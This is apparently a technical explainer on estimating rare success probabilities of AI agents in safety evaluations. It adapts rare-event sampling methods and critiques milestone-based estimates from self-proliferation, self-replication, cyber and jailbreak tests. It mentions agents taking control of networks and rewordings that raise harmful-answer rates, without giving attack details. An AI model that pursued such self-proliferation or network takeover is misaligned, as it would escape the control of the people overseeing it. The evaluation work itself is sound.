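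The chain of paths can also get stuck. If a protein can fold in two different orders, small changes to a path of one kind almost never produce a path of the other. The program can accept a reasonable share of moves for weeks and still generate only paths of the kind it started with. Allen and colleagues note in their 2009 review that forward flux sampling has an advantage here because it builds each path from scratch, although it cannot go back and improve the early part of a path. Researchers have since adapted transition path sampling to text from language models.

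### Processes with a deadline

An agent with a limited budget has less chance of finishing the longer it has been running, so its success rate is not constant. For example, an agent that still needs three discoveries and has a 0.1 probability of making one in each turn will finish with probability 0.89 if it has 50 turns left, but only 0.009 if it has five. A score that counts only completed discoveries gives both states the same value.

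Joshua Berryman and Tanja Schilling's *A General Algorithm for Sampling Rare Events in Non-Equilibrium and Non-Stationary Systems* (2010) introduces stochastic-process rare event sampling, a method for processes whose probabilities change over time. The paper tests it on cases including a model magnet after a sudden change of temperature. The method builds on forward flux sampling but branches its paths at fixed times and tracks each path's age. It makes more branches where few paths are moving towards the event, so that some paths reach the later stages at every age. It estimates the probability of the event as a function of time. Like the weighted ensemble, it needs a sensible division of the states into bins.

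The weighted ensemble is also unbiased for such a process, since the proof above already uses the probability of reaching the target by a fixed time. But if the bins do not account for the deadline, the method wastes copies on trajectories that have come far but have too little time left to reach the target.

| Method | What it saves | Order it imposes | What is unbiased | What can fail silently |
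|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward flux sampling | The full state at each arrival at a surface | Every path must cross all surfaces in turn | The product of crossing probabilities, if the first crossings are a fair sample | The stored first crossings lack a rare, favourable kind |
| Weighted ensemble | The full state and weight of every trajectory at each check | None | The weight that arrives by a fixed time, for any bins | Most runs miss the main route and come out far too low |
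| Transition path sampling | One successful path with its intermediate states | None, until one wants a probability | Long-run averages over successful paths | All sampled paths are of one type |
| Stochastic-process rare event sampling | The full state, weight and age at fixed times | None | The probability by each time, if the weights correct for the branching | The bins starve a route, or ignore the time left |

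### What each method would require of an agent test

Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting two of these methods, the weighted ensemble and stochastic-process rare event sampling, to agents. Neither method requires agents to pass milestones in a fixed order, a requirement that had led to underestimates in their experiments.

In a weighted ensemble of agent runs, the evaluator would pause every run at fixed intervals of turns or tokens, score the runs, sort them into bins, then copy some and delete others. As in splitting, each copy needs the full state of the run, and the copies must be able to diverge, which they can't do if the model always selects its most probable token and the environment is deterministic. A run that finishes the task stops and keeps its weight, even if it skipped milestones, and the estimated success rate is the total weight of the finished runs. Because a test has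 a definite start and end, the evaluator doesn't need to return successful runs to the beginning or wait for a steady flow, the way chemists do.

With five bins and ten runs in each, at most 50 agents run at a time, so one repetition costs no more than 50 complete runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy network cost 50 dollars. At that price, one repetition costs at most 2,500 dollars and ten cost at most 25,000. The same money would pay for 500 direct runs, which could lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.6% if they all failed. The weighted ensemble can give estimates far below that, but how reliable they are depends on the bins. The protein simulations show why it is risky to rely on a single repetition, and the average has to include repetitions that return zero.

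Stochastic-process rare event sampling would need the same pauses and copies, plus a record of how much of the budget each run has used. The evaluator would sort runs by both progress and remaining budget. When applied to an agent, the two methods would be very similar in practice.

Forward flux sampling has stricter requirements. The evaluator has to detect when a run first reaches each milestone, and every successful run has to pass the milestones in order. The flux has no role because an agent starts its task once and does not hover around a stable state, so the method reduces to ordinary fixed-effort splitting. A failing run also can't end by returning to a starting state, so it uses its whole budget unless the agent gives up.

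Transition path sampling would have to start from a complete successful run, which an evaluator of rare successes usually lacks. Nobody can run an agent backwards, so the evaluator could only use forward shots, restarting the successful run at a random turn, letting the agent continue, and keeping the new run if it also succeeds. Shots from late turns often succeed without changing the agent's plan, and the earlier shots that could change it will rarely succeed. An evaluator who has seen one break-in could still use the method to learn which steps the agent can vary and still succeed.

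## What an agent's success probability is taken over

The probabilities estimated so far are all for processes whose randomness is specified. The random walk goes up with probability 0.4, and customers join the first queue at an average rate of one per minute. An engineer who simulates an earthquake specifies the distribution of the shaking before choosing a method, and a different distribution would change the building's failure probability. Reports on agents often give only a count, such as one success in ten attempts, and omit what differed between the attempts.

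Let $x$ stand for everything settled before a run starts, such as the task variant, the wording of the instructions, the agent's software and its budget. From there the agent succeeds with probability $q(x)$, the committor of the starting state. If $x$ varies from run to run with distribution $D$, the success rate is

$$p = E_{x\sim D}\,[\,q(x)\,].$$

Every estimate from a set of runs is an estimate of this average for some $D$, even if the evaluator never chose one deliberately.

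### What can vary between attempts

| Source of randomness | If the evaluator fixes it, the rate applies to | If it varies, the rate applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The model's single most probable output | The whole spread of the model's outputs |
| Prompt wording | One exact text | People who ask for the same thing in different words |
| Task variant | One network or program | A family of tasks, in proportions that someone has to choose |
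| Environment and outside services | One frozen copy | Conditions that include outages, delays and changed websites |
| Agent software | One version of the tools and instructions | A mixture of versions |
| Budget | One limit on tokens, time or money | Users with different limits |
| User or attacker | One script | A population, from casual users to patient experts |

These choices can change an agent's measured success rate far more than the noise in a test does. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on 500 software bugs. The model Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of them with one set of agent software and 34.9% with another. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, also made a difference: DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

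Wording can shift a rate by much larger factors. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was $9.3\times10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with one of the rewordings. The average over all 26 wordings is therefore at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original. The estimate for the original comes from importance sampling and is far too small for the 10,000 direct samples used as a check to confirm, but a rate of 0.19 shows up within a few tries.

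*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors and delays among the reasons an agent's results differ between runs of the same task. Such disturbances in the environment can affect many runs at once. If an outside service is down for an afternoon, all the runs from that afternoon fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

### Random inputs or random outputs

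Research on rare outputs of language models usually varies either the input or the output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) vary the input by drawing random strings of, for example, English words or fragments of Python code. The model always outputs its most probable next token, and the rare event is that this token is a particular one. The same input therefore always gives the same output, just as a structural model of a building always gives the same response to the same shaking, and $p$ is the probability of drawing an input that triggers the event. Angell et al. and Yang et al. instead fix one input and sample the model's tokens at random, so they estimate $q(x)$ for a single $x$.

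The same model can look very different in the two settings. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

At temperature zero, the probability of success over outputs for a fixed input is close to 0 or 1. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the most probable token is twice as probable as the runner-up at $T=1$, it is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as probable at $T=0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, so does the runner-up's probability, and in the limit the same input always leads to the same output, which either succeeds or fails. A success probability between 0 and 1 can then come only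 from variation in the input.

In practice, a little randomness remains even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test at that setting in which Horace He gave a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which affects the rounding. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. A rare event at temperature zero can therefore have a measured rate of 0.8% that depends on how busy the server was and may not recur on another server.

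Agents' results vary at temperature zero too. One agent's scores on the 500 software bugs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs.

Even when inputs are drawn at random, the success probability depends on the distribution someone chose for them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply subset simulation to prompts. They draw 200 normal random numbers and turn them into a 40-token prompt using a language model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. The rare event is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimated probability was 0.545 when the prompts came from its own embeddings and 0.0093 when they came from those of a small Qwen model. Both estimates can be right because they are averages over different prompts. Eshra and colleagues use the estimates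 to compare models under the same distribution, not to forecast what real users will see.

### A hundred variants of one task

Suppose a task has 100 variants, for example networks with different configurations. The agent can never complete 99 of them, and it completes the last one in 1% of attempts. If every variant is equally likely, the average success rate is $0.01\times0.01 = 10^{-4}$. What this implies for a thousand attempts depends on who picks the variant and when:

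| How the variant is chosen | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random, again for each attempt | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| At random, once for all attempts | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| By an attacker who knows which one is possible | 10 | 99.996% |

In the first row, each attempt succeeds independently with probability $10^{-4}$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000}$. In the second, the agent faces the possible variant with probability 0.01 and then almost certainly succeeds at least once. The expected number of successes is the same in both rows, but with a single draw of the variant, successes come in groups of about ten.

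The formula $1-(1-p)^m$ for the chance of at least one success in $m$ attempts therefore assumes a fresh draw each time. If the same draw is kept, the chance is $1-E[(1-q(x))^m]$, which is never larger, because $(1-q)^m$ is convex in $q$ and so its average is at least its value at the average $q$. The first row applies to an attacker who can try a thousand companies, the second to one stuck with a single company's network, and the third to one who can recognise the weak network before starting.

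The same distinction affects the evaluator's own estimate. If the evaluator draws $M$ variants at random and runs each one $r$ times, the share of successful runs has variance

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q(x))}{M} + \frac{E[q(x)(1-q(x))]}{Mr}.$$

Running each variant more times shrinks only the second term. With a single variant, the relative error stays near 1,000% no matter how many runs the evaluator makes. The remedy is to use more variants, because extra runs cannot make up for too few variants, just as extra copies could not make up for too few arrivals in multilevel splitting.

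The US standards institute NIST recommends that evaluators say which average they mean. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for population accuracy, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. An average also hides whether results vary more between questions or between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but results varied more between questions on one set and more between repeated answers on the other. Retrying a question helps more on the second set.

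### How much success rates differ between problems

Success rates vary so much between real tasks that the formula for identical tasks is badly wrong. With one set of agent software, DeepSWE-preview fixed 34.4% of the software bugs on a single attempt. If every bug had that success rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed for 88% of the bugs, and all five would succeed for 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent fixes some bugs nearly every time and others hardly ever. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar mixture in 32 coding scenarios run five times each, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 varied.

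Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. On a single problem with success rate $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. The average over problems can fall much more slowly. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their mean is one half, and the average chance of failing ten times is $\int_0^1(1-p)^{10}\,dp = 1/11$, or 9%. If every problem had a success rate of one half, that chance would be 0.1%.

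Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the hardest problems determine how fast the average falls. Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is $C\,p^{\,b-1}$. For many attempts, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so

$$1-\text{pass@}k \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is a power law. With $b=0.3$, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of unsolved problems. They found such densities in data on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which gave in to every jailbreak prompt within the permitted number of attempts and so had no tail of very hard cases. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law, and *Don't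 Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves the opposite case as well: if very low success rates are sufficiently scarce, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of $k$.

Extrapolating such a curve to a million attempts depends on success rates that nobody has measured. With 10,000 runs per problem, rates of one in a million and one in a billion will both usually be measured as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues assume a shape for the distribution of success rates and fit it to account for the share of problems below the smallest measurable rate. On artificial data with a known exponent $b$, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. But if some problems are impossible, as in the 100-variant example, the curve levels off, and a fitted power law would predict successes that won't happen.

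### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the other end of the distribution, the queries most likely to produce a harmful output. The goal is to predict how a model will behave on, say, 100,000 queries after testing it on 1,000. The method measures the probability of a harmful output for each test query, then extrapolates how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

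Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that $-\ln Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. For example, if $Q(100)=10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)=10^{-5}$, that factor is 5/6. Two more tenfold increases reduce the magnitude of the exponent from 5 to 4.17 and then to 3.47, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about $3\times10^{-4}$. The fit uses the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

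Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%. Other forecasts estimated the chance of at least one harmful output when every query is asked once, which corresponds to a fresh draw for each attempt. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous by itself.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can read directly from the model. An agent's chance of finishing a task can't be read this way, so an evaluator would first have to estimate a very small $q(x)$ for each task, for example by splitting. The forecasts also require test queries and later queries to come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted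 the worst case among unseen rewordings, but they divided the rewordings at random, which guarantees that both parts have the same distribution.

### Success as a function of budget

A success rate also depends on how much the agent may spend. A July 2026 note by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure (METR, 2026). The score can be the probability of completing one task. A single number is enough if the score levels off at a modest budget, but if the score keeps rising, a rate means little unless the budget is also given.

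AISI reports that on its cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, though it warns that its samples are too small to give precise rates. This pattern can't extend down to rare successes. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time with 100 million tokens and loses five points with each halving, the line reaches zero at 6.25 million tokens, where the true rate could be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

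An agent's success probability also depends on how its turns are divided into runs. The agent in the earlier deadline example, which needs three discoveries, has an 89% chance of finishing in a single run of 50 turns. If the same 50 turns are split into ten separate runs of five, the chance that at least one succeeds is 8%, because each run starts without any discoveries. Success also depends on the rules for submitting answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), letting models submit repeatedly raised scores on all five main benchmarks.

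Evaluators can save money by making only long runs and counting how many had succeeded by each smaller budget. METR points out that these counts match the results of separate runs with smaller budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. An agent that knows it has only an hour may try a quick attack that it would have put off if it had a week.

### What a report must state

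Whether an estimator is biased depends on which value it is meant to estimate, so the report needs to state that value. Suppose an evaluator runs one of the 100 variants a thousand times. The fraction of runs that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the success rate on that variant. It is also an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the average over all variants if the evaluator drew the variant at random. If the evaluator instead picked the variant that looked easiest, and it was the only possible one, the estimate of the average is 100 times too high.

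An evaluator who reports a tiny probability therefore has to give the value of everything held fixed and the distribution of everything that varied. The evaluator also has to specify which draws were fresh for each attempt and which were shared across attempts, and to define an attempt by its budget, the number of submissions allowed and the rule for judging success. For example, an evaluator might report the probability that a given version of an agent takes full control of a network drawn afresh for each run from a published list of 100. Each run would use temperature 1, at most 100 million tokens, one submission and no human help, and would start with all services reset. If nobody can defend a distribution, as with attackers who adapt, the evaluator can report a separate rate for each of several fully specified attackers.

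## The milestone method compared with multilevel splitting

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested agents on self-proliferation tasks, in which an agent sets up its own infrastructure or acquires resources. They estimated an agent's chance of completing a task by multiplying its success rates at separate milestones. This milestone method resembles multilevel splitting with the milestones as levels, but the two methods start their runs from different states.

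### DeepMind's procedure

In the milestone method, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe it, the evaluator lists the milestones in the order the agent must pass them. For each milestone, a human writes a prepared state, a starting point in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The agent makes ten attempts from each prepared state.

A Bayesian calculation then combines the results. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the test. After $s$ successes in $n$ runs, the plausibility of a rate $r$ is proportional to $r^s(1-r)^{n-s}$, and the mean of this distribution is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Treating the milestones as independent and multiplying their rates gives a distribution for the success rate of the whole task. DeepMind reported the value below which 97.5% of that distribution lies. (It exists even when every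 run at every milestone has failed, a case that needs separate treatment.)

The uniform prior alone makes the estimate biased. Suppose four milestones have 5, 2, 8 and 1 successes in ten runs each. The product of the fractions is 0.8%, but the product of the Bayesian means is 1.6%. In general, a stage with true rate $r$ gets an average estimate of

$$\frac{nr+1}{n+2},$$

which is too high if $r$ is below one half and too low if it is above. For a stage with a rate of 0.1 and ten runs, the average is 0.167. Six such stages have a true product of one in a million and an average estimate of 21 in a million. With 100 runs per stage, the average is 1.6 in a million.

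DeepMind used milestones only when no complete run had succeeded, and this rule adds a smaller bias. Direct sampling is right on average because its many zeros balance its occasional high estimates. If the evaluator replaces each zero with a milestone estimate that averages $m$, the combined procedure averages $p+(1-p)^n m$. When the event is rare and the milestone estimate is accurate, this average is almost $2p$.

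### Where the conditions of splitting hold

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the method that is closer to splitting. They ran the agent up to the first milestone 100 times and saved the runs that passed. They then started each of the next 100 runs from a saved run picked at random, and repeated this for every later milestone.

| Condition for splitting | DeepMind's prepared states | Højmark and colleagues' saved runs |
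|---|---|---|
| Each copy has the full state | No run to copy, since a human writes the starting point | Saves the run's text and the number of messages left |
| Restarts come from actual arrivals, drawn fairly | No | Yes |
| Each restart gets fresh randomness | Yes, if the model samples its tokens | Yes, at temperature 1 |
| Every successful run passes every level | Assumed | Assumed, and enforced by the grading in one of two comparisons |

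Picking survivors at random with replacement is fixed-effort splitting as *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) describes it. The product of the fractions is therefore unbiased if the other conditions hold.

The number of messages left is part of the state because each run had a limit of 30 messages. An agent that uses 25 of them to reach the first milestone has little chance of passing the second. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) deals with a similar deadline in a simulated wireless network. The rare event is a delay that stays above a limit for too long, so the saved state includes a counter of how long the delay has already been above the limit. A prepared state has no natural value for such a counter. If an evaluator gives every milestone a fresh message budget, the agent has more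 time than it would in a full run.

Prepared states have a practical advantage in that they let the evaluator test the last milestone even if no agent has ever reached it. With splitting, ten runs and a first-stage success rate of 0.1 leave a 35% chance that no run reaches the first milestone. The estimated success rate is then zero, and the evaluator learns nothing about the later stages.

### How much variance the milestones remove

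Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20, so that the whole task succeeds once in 400 attempts. With 100 complete runs, the squared relative error is $399/100 = 3.99$. With 100 runs per milestone and equally good starting states, it is

$$\left(1+\frac{19}{100}\right)^2-1 = 0.416,$$

which is 9.6 times smaller. Ten million simulated repetitions gave a factor of about 9.5. The relative error falls from 200% to 65%.

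The comparison assumes that 200 stage runs use as much compute as 100 complete runs. This is fair if a run that fails the first milestone continues until it uses up its budget. If it stops when it fails, only about five of the 100 complete runs start the second stage. The compute for 200 stage runs is then enough for about 190 complete runs, and the factor falls to five.

Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance when each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds exactly. Write $a_i=(1-p_i)/p_i$, so that $1/p_i = 1+a_i$. The squared relative errors of the two methods are

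$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\prod_i(1+a_i)-1\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \prod_i\left(1+\frac{a_i}{N}\right)-1 ,$$

the first for $N$ complete runs and the second for $N$ runs per milestone. Multiplying out the products gives the same terms in both, except that in the second expression some are divided by a higher power of $N$. The second can therefore never be larger. Both versions of the proof require the stage estimates to be independent, which they are not when the saved runs differ in quality. López uses a similar formula for wireless networks and says openly that it ignores the dependence between stages.

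### Ten tasks with measured success rates

Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone estimates with complete runs on ten tasks, using GPT-4o for six and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo for four. The agents worked in a terminal, wrote Python code and solved puzzles, and were instructed to submit an answer at each milestone. The researchers graded 100 complete runs per task, first under a strict rule that required the agent to submit every milestone correctly and in order, and then by the final answer alone.

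| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Running time to the Moon | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
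| Scavenger hunt through files | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales table | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict grading, nine of the ten rates from complete runs lay inside the 97.5% intervals of the milestone estimates. This is about as good as one could expect, because the "true" rates come from only 100 runs each. They have sampling errors of roughly the same size as the estimates, so at least one rate in ten should fall outside its interval even if both procedures are unbiased.

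When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates were above the interval. On the Moon and Collatz tasks, the rate was less than two percentage points above the upper limit, a difference that sampling error in the complete runs could easily explain. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the other five differences, which include 35 points on the freon task and 40 points on the scavenger hunt.

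The experiment is a good test of how excluded routes affect the estimate, because the same complete runs produced both sets of rates. It is a weaker test of the method on rare events, because nine of the tasks had success rates of 20% or more, which direct sampling can measure well. The only rare success was on the task that missed under strict grading.

### Seven starting states

In that task, the agent has to modify a program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Seven of the 100 first-stage runs passed. The final estimate was 0.1%, while one of 100 complete runs succeeded. With uniform priors, seven successes in the first stage and none in the second give $\frac{8}{102}\cdot\frac{1}{102} = 0.08\%$, which rounds to the published figure. One success in the second stage would have given 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%, so the second stage probably had no successes.

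Rerunning the second stage from a human-written solution gave an overall estimate of 4.3%, which implies that about 55% of those runs succeeded. The seven saved solutions looked poor by comparison, and the researchers suspected that these had lowered the second-stage success rate. Poor solutions explain why the human's solution gave a higher estimate, but not why the splitting estimate was lower than the rate from complete runs, since in a complete run the agent also has to continue from its own first-stage solution. To explain that, the seven would have to be worse than the agent's usual solutions, which can easily happen by chance.

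A simple model reproduces all three numbers. Suppose a quarter of the agent's first-stage solutions are as good a starting point as the human's, with a 55% chance of success in the second stage, and the rest never lead to success. The true rate is then $0.07\times0.25\times0.55 = 0.96\%$. The chance that none of seven solutions is good is $0.75^7$, or 13%. In that case every second-stage run fails, however many there are. The estimate is still unbiased before the Bayesian adjustment, because other repetitions would include two or three good solutions and give estimates that are too high.

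The published interval is far too narrow in this model because it treats the 100 second-stage runs as independent. Given seven arrivals, the relative error of the second stage is 25% by the coin-tossing formula but 68% by the formula that allows for differences between arrivals. After seven poor solutions in a row, the true share of good ones could still be as high as 41%, at the 97.5% level. With a first-stage rate of 7%, the overall success rate could then be 1.6%, so the 1% from complete runs is no longer surprising.

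That 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. Its exact 95% confidence interval is 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both the splitting estimate and the 4.3% from the human's solution. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about 10% of the time.

The method itself may also be biased. The protocol lists the run's text and message count as saved, but a task about modifying a program also depends on the files, and an agent that resumed with the original files would probably fail. However, the Collatz task also builds on scripts from earlier stages, and its estimate was close to the rate from complete runs. On balance, the outlier more likely reflects an interval that ignores the variation between seven starting states than a biased method. Repeating the whole procedure, including the first stage, would help distinguish the two explanations. In the simple model,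 the average over many repetitions would approach 1%, but if the restarts lost the files, it would stay near zero.

A cheaper check is to count successes separately for each starting state and use the counts to estimate $V$, the variance of the success probability between arrivals. If each state gets $k$ runs and the number of successes varies between states with variance $V_s$, the estimate in *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events* is

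$$V = \frac{V_s/k - r(1-r)}{k-1},$$

where $r$ is the overall success rate of the stage. The formula subtracts the variation that coin tossing alone would produce. In this case it would have given no warning. If all the runs fail, $V_s$ and $r$ are both zero, and so is the estimate of $V$. The number of starting states, seven, was a better warning. Getting 70 of them would have taken about 1,000 first-stage runs.

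### Which way each error goes

The milestone method excludes successes that skip a milestone or reach the milestones out of order. Excluding them can only lower the estimate, as it does for a random walk that can jump over a level. Even with perfect restarts and unlimited runs, the estimate would equal the true success rate multiplied by the share of successes that pass every milestone in order.

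On the freon task, 58 of the 91 runs with the right final answer had also passed the milestones in order, as had 46 of 79 in the scavenger hunt. That share could be much smaller when success is rare. If the planned route works once in a million attempts and an unforeseen shortcut works once in 10,000, the milestone estimate is about 100 times too low.

Agents miss milestones for several reasons. In one of DeepMind's tasks, an agent could install a software package before signing up for a web service, although the milestones had the opposite order. In the Moon task, the evaluators expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. An agent can also guess an intermediate result, or get it right and forget to submit it. Forgetting to submit is a recording failure rather than a different route, but it lowers the estimate in the same way. The method suits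 tasks whose steps have only one sensible order, such as downloading Bitcoin software, creating a wallet and generating an address.

Prepared states can raise or lower the estimate, and errors went in both directions in early trials in the same project. A human's solution may be cleaner than anything the agent produces, as it probably was in the program task. But a prepared state can lack things the agent would have picked up on the way, such as a password it had noticed or a plan for the next steps. The agent may also do worse when it has to work out someone else's half-finished code than it would with its own.

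The milestone estimate can be wrong even if each prepared state accurately represents an average run. Suppose half of all runs follow a good plan, which passes each stage with probability 0.9, and half follow a bad plan, which passes each stage with probability 0.1. If the agent starts afresh at every milestone and picks a plan at random, the measured pass rate is 0.5 at each stage, and the estimate for ten stages is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. In a complete run the agent keeps its plan, so the true success rate is $\tfrac12(0.9^{10}+0.1^{10})$, or about 17%. Nearly all runs that reach the later milestones have the good plan. The prepared states don't reflect this selection, but multilevel splitting does because it restarts from the states of runs that reached the previous level.

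Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides every attempt. If the factor is favourable with probability $r$, each of two milestones has a success rate of $r$ when tested separately. Multiplying these rates gives $r^2$, but the true probability of passing both is $r$. With $r=0.001$, the method estimates a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

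But the estimate is too high when a choice helps early and hurts later. Suppose the agent usually passes the first milestone with a quick hack that makes the second almost impossible. If the second stage starts from a prepared state with well-written code, the agent passes it more often than it would from its own code, which inflates the product of the two success rates. An evaluator who doesn't know how the prepared state differs from the states the agent reaches on its own can't correct the estimate, or even tell whether it is too high or too low.

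### Milestones in tests of stronger agents

No one appears to have published a replication of the ten-task comparison on stronger agents in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents reconstruct images from scientific measurements. It separately tests whether a model can plan the work and write the individual functions, then tests whether a team of agents built on that model can complete the whole task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agents completed 17 of 57 tasks. The model had passed both separate tests on only five of those 17 and had failed both on three.

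Multiplying the results of the separate tests would have given zero for the other 12 tasks. The agents completed some of these tasks by checking their own results and correcting mistakes, which a test of one component doesn't allow. This suggests that the bias of the milestone method could grow as agents get better at recovering from a failed step, but the benchmark doesn't measure that bias because its components are not milestones within a single run.

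Other recent evaluations use milestones to find out where agents fail. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a self-replication test with four milestones, run on 21 model variants. Most variants always passed the first two milestones, but few completed the task, and the best success rate it mentions is 70%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a security test described in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), checkpoints showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly failed to obtain something it was supposed to reuse later, although it had seemed to be bad at reusing it.

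This kind of diagnosis needs no prepared states, but it doesn't make small success rates any easier to measure. If $N_1$ of $N$ complete runs pass the first milestone and $N_2$ of those pass the second and finish the task, the product of the stage rates is

$$\frac{N_1}{N}\cdot\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \frac{N_2}{N},$$

which is the direct-sampling estimate again, with the same variance. The gain from milestones comes entirely from the extra runs that start partway through the task, and so do the errors from unsuitable starting states.

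## What must be saved to restart an agent

Multilevel splitting is unbiased only if each copy has the same chance of success from that point on as the run it was copied from. For a random walk, copying the position is enough, unless some walkers carry a load that affects how they move. For an agent, it is less obvious what must be copied.

The requirement rests on the Markov property. A process has this property if its current state alone determines the probabilities of what happens next:

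$$P(X_{t+1}=y \mid X_t, X_{t-1},\dots,X_0) = P(X_{t+1}=y\mid X_t).$$

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than the process. The state must include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The walk with loads has this property if the state is the position and the load, but not if it is the position alone. Any process has it if the state is the entire history.

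A progress score doesn't contain enough information to restart an agent. Hodgson and colleagues point out that the score generally isn't a Markov process even when the full process behind it is, so knowing only that the agent has passed milestone three leaves out information about what will happen next. The entire history includes events that nobody recorded, so an evaluator can't save all of it. An evaluator can save a checkpoint, a record from which software can resume the run, but must then determine whether it contains everything that affects the future.

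### The contents of a checkpoint

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the copy differs |
|---|---|
| Conversation and notes | The agent loses a password it had noticed, or forgets a wrong idea it had settled on |
| Files and running programs | The agent relies on a script or server that no longer exists |
| Remaining budget | A run that was almost out of time gets a second chance |
| Outside accounts and services | A one-time code no longer works, or another copy has changed the data |
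| Settings fixed at the start of the run | An obstacle appears that the original run never faced |

Software for running agents often saves only some of this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that can return an agent to an earlier point, and describe five of them in detail:

| System | Restores the conversation | Restores files | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
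| LangGraph, CrewAI | Yes | No | No |
| Hermes | Undoes the latest turn only | Project files | No |
| Cline | Yes | Project files | No |
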